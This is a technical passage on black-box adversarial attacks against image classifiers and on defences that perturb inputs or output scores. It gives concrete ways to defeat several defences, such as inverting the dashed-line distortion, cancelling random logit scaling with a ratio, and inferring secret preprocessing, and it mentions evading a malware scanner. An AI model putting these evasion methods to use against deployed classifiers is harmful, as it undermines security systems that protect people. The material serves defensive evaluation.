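The attacker can respond by making larger changes. Qin and colleagues found that the NES attack, which averages gradient estimates as described above, almost never failed when its changes and the defender's noise were both 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1). But larger changes give a poorer estimate when the score doesn't change linearly with the input. On ImageNet, raising the size of the changes, μ, from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

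The attacker can also repeat each query and average the scores. With ten repeats and equal noise, an attacker using random search misjudges about 13% of candidates in the linear model instead of 30%.

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, proposed almost the same defence. They tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and concluded that even small noise could neutralise most query attacks with little loss of accuracy or speed. Later tests by Dashtbani and colleagues were less favourable. With noise of 0.01 (about 2.5 colour levels), the Square attack still succeeded on 89.8% of CIFAR-10 images within 10,000 queries, though its perturbation budget was 12.75/255, somewhat above the usual 8/255.

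### Changing the scores instead

Three papers from 2026 alter the scores that the system returns instead of the input. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the scores by a random number. Fu and colleagues pass the winning label's lead through a fixed, jagged function. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues) computes a fixed distortion for each picture that points the attacker in a wrong direction. All three keep the winning label, so they don't reduce accuracy, but they also don't protect against attacks that use only labels.

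| Defence | What it changes | What averaging repeated queries does | Effect on label-only attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small input noise | Input | Recovers the average score, at the cost of more queries | Some, since noise can change the label |
| Random logit scaling | Scores | Reduces the random fluctuation | None |
| Gradient confusion | Scores | Nothing, since the same picture gets the same scores | None |
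| Dashed-line defence | Scores | Nothing in the fixed version | None |

Random logit scaling draws a new factor $m$ for every query, for example between 0.5 and 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. Suppose the network gives "tabby cat" 60% and "desktop computer" 40%. A factor of 0.5 changes the cat's probability to 55%, and a factor of 10 changes it to 98%. The cat's lead can vary between 10 and 97 points without any change to the picture.

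Dashtbani and colleagues compared this with adding noise to the input on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent. Bandit also estimates gradients, while SignHunter searches for their signs.

| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | NES | Bandit | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Input noise of 0.01 | 0.8 | 96.3 | 46.6 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
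| Input noise of 0.02 | 3.4 | 88.4 | 54.9 | 79.0 | 60.3 |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 79.4 | 25.7 | 59.9 | 18.8 |
| Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 73.0 | 1.6 | 43.1 | 17.9 |

They then gave the Square attack several queries per picture to average.

| Queries averaged | Input noise of 0.01 | Scaling by 0.5 to 10 | Scaling by 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 40.5 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 77.4 | 50.5 | 41.2 |
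| 10 | 82.7 | 55.5 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 97.0 | 62.5 | 75.7 |
| 100 | 83.7 | 74.1 | 73.2 |

The first three rows allow 1,000 steps, so an attacker who averages ten queries per step uses up to 10,000. In the previous table, spending 10,000 queries on more steps without averaging worked at least as well. Averaging 25 queries did much better, although those runs used a different number of pictures. Averaging 100 probably succeeded less often against input noise because the attack ran out of queries before taking enough steps.

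Averaging is a clumsy way to remove a random factor that multiplies every logit. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the three highest logits, the factor cancels in

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1-z_2}{z_1-z_3}.$$

Multiplying all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of the gap between the highest and second-highest to the gap between the highest and third-highest. Logits of 6, 4 and 1 give 0.4, and so do 60, 40 and 10. The ratio reaches zero when the two highest logits are equal, so an attacker can minimise it directly, with one query per picture. The scale-free loss that Croce and Hein used in AutoAttack relies on the same cancellation. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the system returns the scaled logits, so an attacker in their threat model could compute the ratio, but their adaptive tests of the defence use only averaging. If the system returned rounded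 probabilities instead, most of them would round to zero when the factor was large, and the attacker would have to repeat a query until a small factor came up.

### Undoing a fixed distortion

The dashed-line defence divides possible leads into intervals of length τ. A lead of $k\tau + r$, where $r$ is the position within its interval, becomes one of two values:

$$k\tau + h\tau + (1-h)r \quad\text{or}\quad k\tau + h\tau - hr.$$

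The lead that the system reports depends on which of many narrow bands $r$ falls into. Fu and colleagues use τ = 6 and h = 0.3. If the cat's true lead is 4.0, the system reports 0.6. An attacker who reduces the true lead to 3.9 sees 4.53, and one who reduces it to 3.8 sees 0.66. Both improvements look like setbacks, so the attacker rejects them and gets stuck.

An earlier defence, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), also changes the model's scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Fu and colleagues defeated it by reversing the search whenever it stalled. Dashtbani and colleagues independently found the same weakness, and in their test on CIFAR-10, reversing the search raised the Square attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%.

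Fu and colleagues tested their defence against the ordinary Square attack, the reversing version and two other attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly beforehand, with 2,500 queries per image.

| How the Square attack chooses candidates | No defence | Input noise of 0.01 | AAA (sine version) | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
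| Keeps those that lower the reported lead | 1.6 | 46.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverses when it stalls | 5.9 | 55.5 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Also accepts worse ones half the time | 36.4 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Accepts worse ones less often over time | 58.1 | 56.7 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

The dashed-line defence has the highest worst-case accuracy, 60.9%. But the attack that produced this figure is so undirected that even the undefended network kept 58.1% accuracy against it. The attack hardly uses the scores, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defence hides them.

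An attacker who knows τ and h can do far better. The first of the two possible values always lies in the upper 70% of its interval and the second in the lower 30%, so the reported lead shows which formula the system used. If the reported lead is $k\tau + o$, the true lead is

$$k\tau + \frac{o-h\tau}{1-h}\ \text{ when } o \ge h\tau, \qquad k\tau + \frac{h\tau-o}{h}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A reported lead of 0.6 gives (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4.0, the true lead. An attacker who recovers the true lead from every query can use the ordinary Square attack as if the network were undefended, and accuracy on the undefended network was 1.6%. Fu and colleagues did not test this attack, and they argue that an attacker can't tell which of the two formulas applies. A defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker could probably estimate them from the scores of ordinary pictures, since about half the reported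 leads would fall in the lowest 30% of each interval.

Fu and colleagues found a weakness in a version that picks between the two formulas at random. The attacker repeats a query until both values appear, then uses the larger one. The paper says this takes five queries on average, but the average is three when the two values are equally likely.

Gradient confusion is harder to undo because the distortion depends on the network's own gradients. For each picture, the system solves an optimisation problem to find new class probabilities that keep the same top class but make the apparent gradient point away from the true one. This adds about 15% to the time per picture. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 30.7% of pictures against gradient confusion, compared with 47.3% against random logit scaling and 80.5% against input noise of 0.01.

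On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities summed to 0.58 on average, enough to lower the probability of "cat" from 90% to 61%. The altered scores would badly mislead anyone who used them to judge the network's confidence.

Javeri and colleagues correctly argue that averaging can reduce random variation but can't remove a fixed bias. However, the bias they measured still leaves the attacker useful information. The apparent gradient differed from the true one by about 25–28 degrees on average on CIFAR-10, and often by around 50 degrees on ImageNet. A step 50 degrees off the best direction still reduces the true lead by about 64% as much as the best step of the same length. If these angles were the only obstacle, the defence would slow attacks without stopping them. Perhaps the reported scores also jump between neighbouring pictures, which would trap a search as the dashed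 line does.

The adaptive tests don't settle whether the defense withstands attackers who adapt to it, because both adaptive attacks did worse than the ordinary Square attack. On a vision transformer, Square succeeded on 33.8% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 24.0% for averaging ten queries and 30.1% for reversing the search. Averaging was bound to do worse, since nine of every ten queries repeat one the attacker has already made.

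### When one lucky draw is enough

Random defences have a weakness that fixed ones lack. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider an attacker who keeps sending the same picture and needs only one wrong answer. If the system misclassifies it on 5% of draws, the probability of at least one success in 50 tries is

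$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%.$$

A fixed classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting it again. Lucas and colleagues compare a system that makes a new random draw for each query with one that makes a single draw in advance and reuses it for every picture. Both have the same expected accuracy on the first try, but if the first system classifies a picture correctly with probability $p$ on each try, its probability of being correct on all $N$ tries is $p^N$.

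One test measured how repeated submissions affect randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture. The attacker submitted each picture unaltered. Repeated submissions still reduced the random version's accuracy below that of the fixed version, even when each answer was a vote over 100 copies.

Voting helps greatly if errors are rare on each draw. If an image is misclassified on 5% of draws, a majority vote over 101 draws will almost never misclassify it. But if an attacker can raise the error rate to 45%, the vote is wrong about 16% of the time, and the attacker will almost certainly succeed within 50 tries. Voting also gives the attacker steadier scores for estimating which direction to change the image in, as Qin and colleagues point out in arguing for a single noisy copy.

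A defender might instead fix the noise, as Lucas and colleagues recommend. The attacker then gains nothing by repeating an identical query, but the attacker's comparisons also no longer contain random error. Deriving the noise from the picture's contents doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can get new noise by changing one pixel by one level.

The choice depends on how much an attacker gains from a single success. An attacker trying to get malware past an email scanner needs to succeed only once and may be able to fail without penalty. Fooling a car's camera may require the same wrong answer in many consecutive frames, so an occasional error is of little use to the attacker.

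Rate limits can help in the first case. Cutting the attacker from 50 attempts to five lowers the probability of success from 92% to 23%, although an attacker with ten accounts gets all 50 attempts back. The scanner could also pass a file only if two independent draws both classify it as harmless. That reduces the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 0.25%, which adds up to 12% over 50 attempts, but it nearly doubles the share of harmless files that the scanner blocks by mistake.

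A defender can also look for runs of similar queries, since an attack usually sends many slight variations of one picture. Qin and colleagues note that an attacker can spread these queries over a long period, which forces the defender to store and search a long history of queries.

### Working out the preprocessing

Even if a defender keeps the transformation used at inference secret, an attacker may be able to infer it from the model's answers. Suppose the system rounds to eight colour levels and returns exact scores. Raising the cat's red value from 120 to 127 leaves every score unchanged, because both values round to 109. At 128 the scores change. Once an attacker has two values that give different scores, they can find a threshold between them in at most eight queries by repeatedly halving the interval. Finding a second threshold gives the spacing between levels.

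An attacker who sees only labels can still test for a suspected rounding step, but more slowly. The attacker finds pictures so close to the boundary between two classes that tiny changes often flip the label, applies the suspected rounding to each one, and sends both versions. Rounding a picture twice is the same as rounding it once, so the two versions always get the same label if the guess is right, and some labels will differ if it is wrong. The same test works for resizing to a particular size, since resizing the result to that size again changes nothing.

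Random transformations are harder to identify from a few queries, but queries still reveal information about them. An attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly, measure how much its scores vary, and compare that spread with what different transformations produce on their own network. They only need to know the distribution of transformations, not which one will be drawn next. In the attack on Magika described earlier, the attackers narrowed down its secret byte positions by sending files with shifted contents.

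An attacker who knows the preprocessing needs fewer queries. Suppose a system shrinks photographs from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one original pixel for each new one. It then uses only about 5% of the pixels. If an attacker doesn't know this and must limit the total Euclidean size of the perturbation, about 95% of the squared size of each random change falls on pixels that the system discards. An attacker who knows which pixels the system keeps can restrict the changes to those. If the system also rounds pixel values, an attacker who knows the thresholds can make changes just large enough to cross one, so fewer queries return identical scores.

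### Perturbations prepared on another model

An attacker may not need the system's answers, because they can compute the perturbation on a different network, as Kurakin and colleagues did for their printed image of a washing machine. Defences that only distort the scores can't stop this attack, because the attacker doesn't use the scores and the label stays the same. A few levels of input noise are also unlikely to help much, because they hardly weaken the perturbation.

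Larger transformations can stop a transferred perturbation if the attacker didn't prepare for them, as random resizing and padding seem to have done in the NIPS contest. They protect much less once the attacker knows the design and trains substitute networks to match it, as happened in the re-evaluation of SHIELD.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by preparing several perturbed versions of a picture on substitute networks and using queries only to find out which one works. A rate limit that stops a search of thousands of queries may still allow one query per version, so a defender should test the system against transferred perturbations as well as the Square attack.
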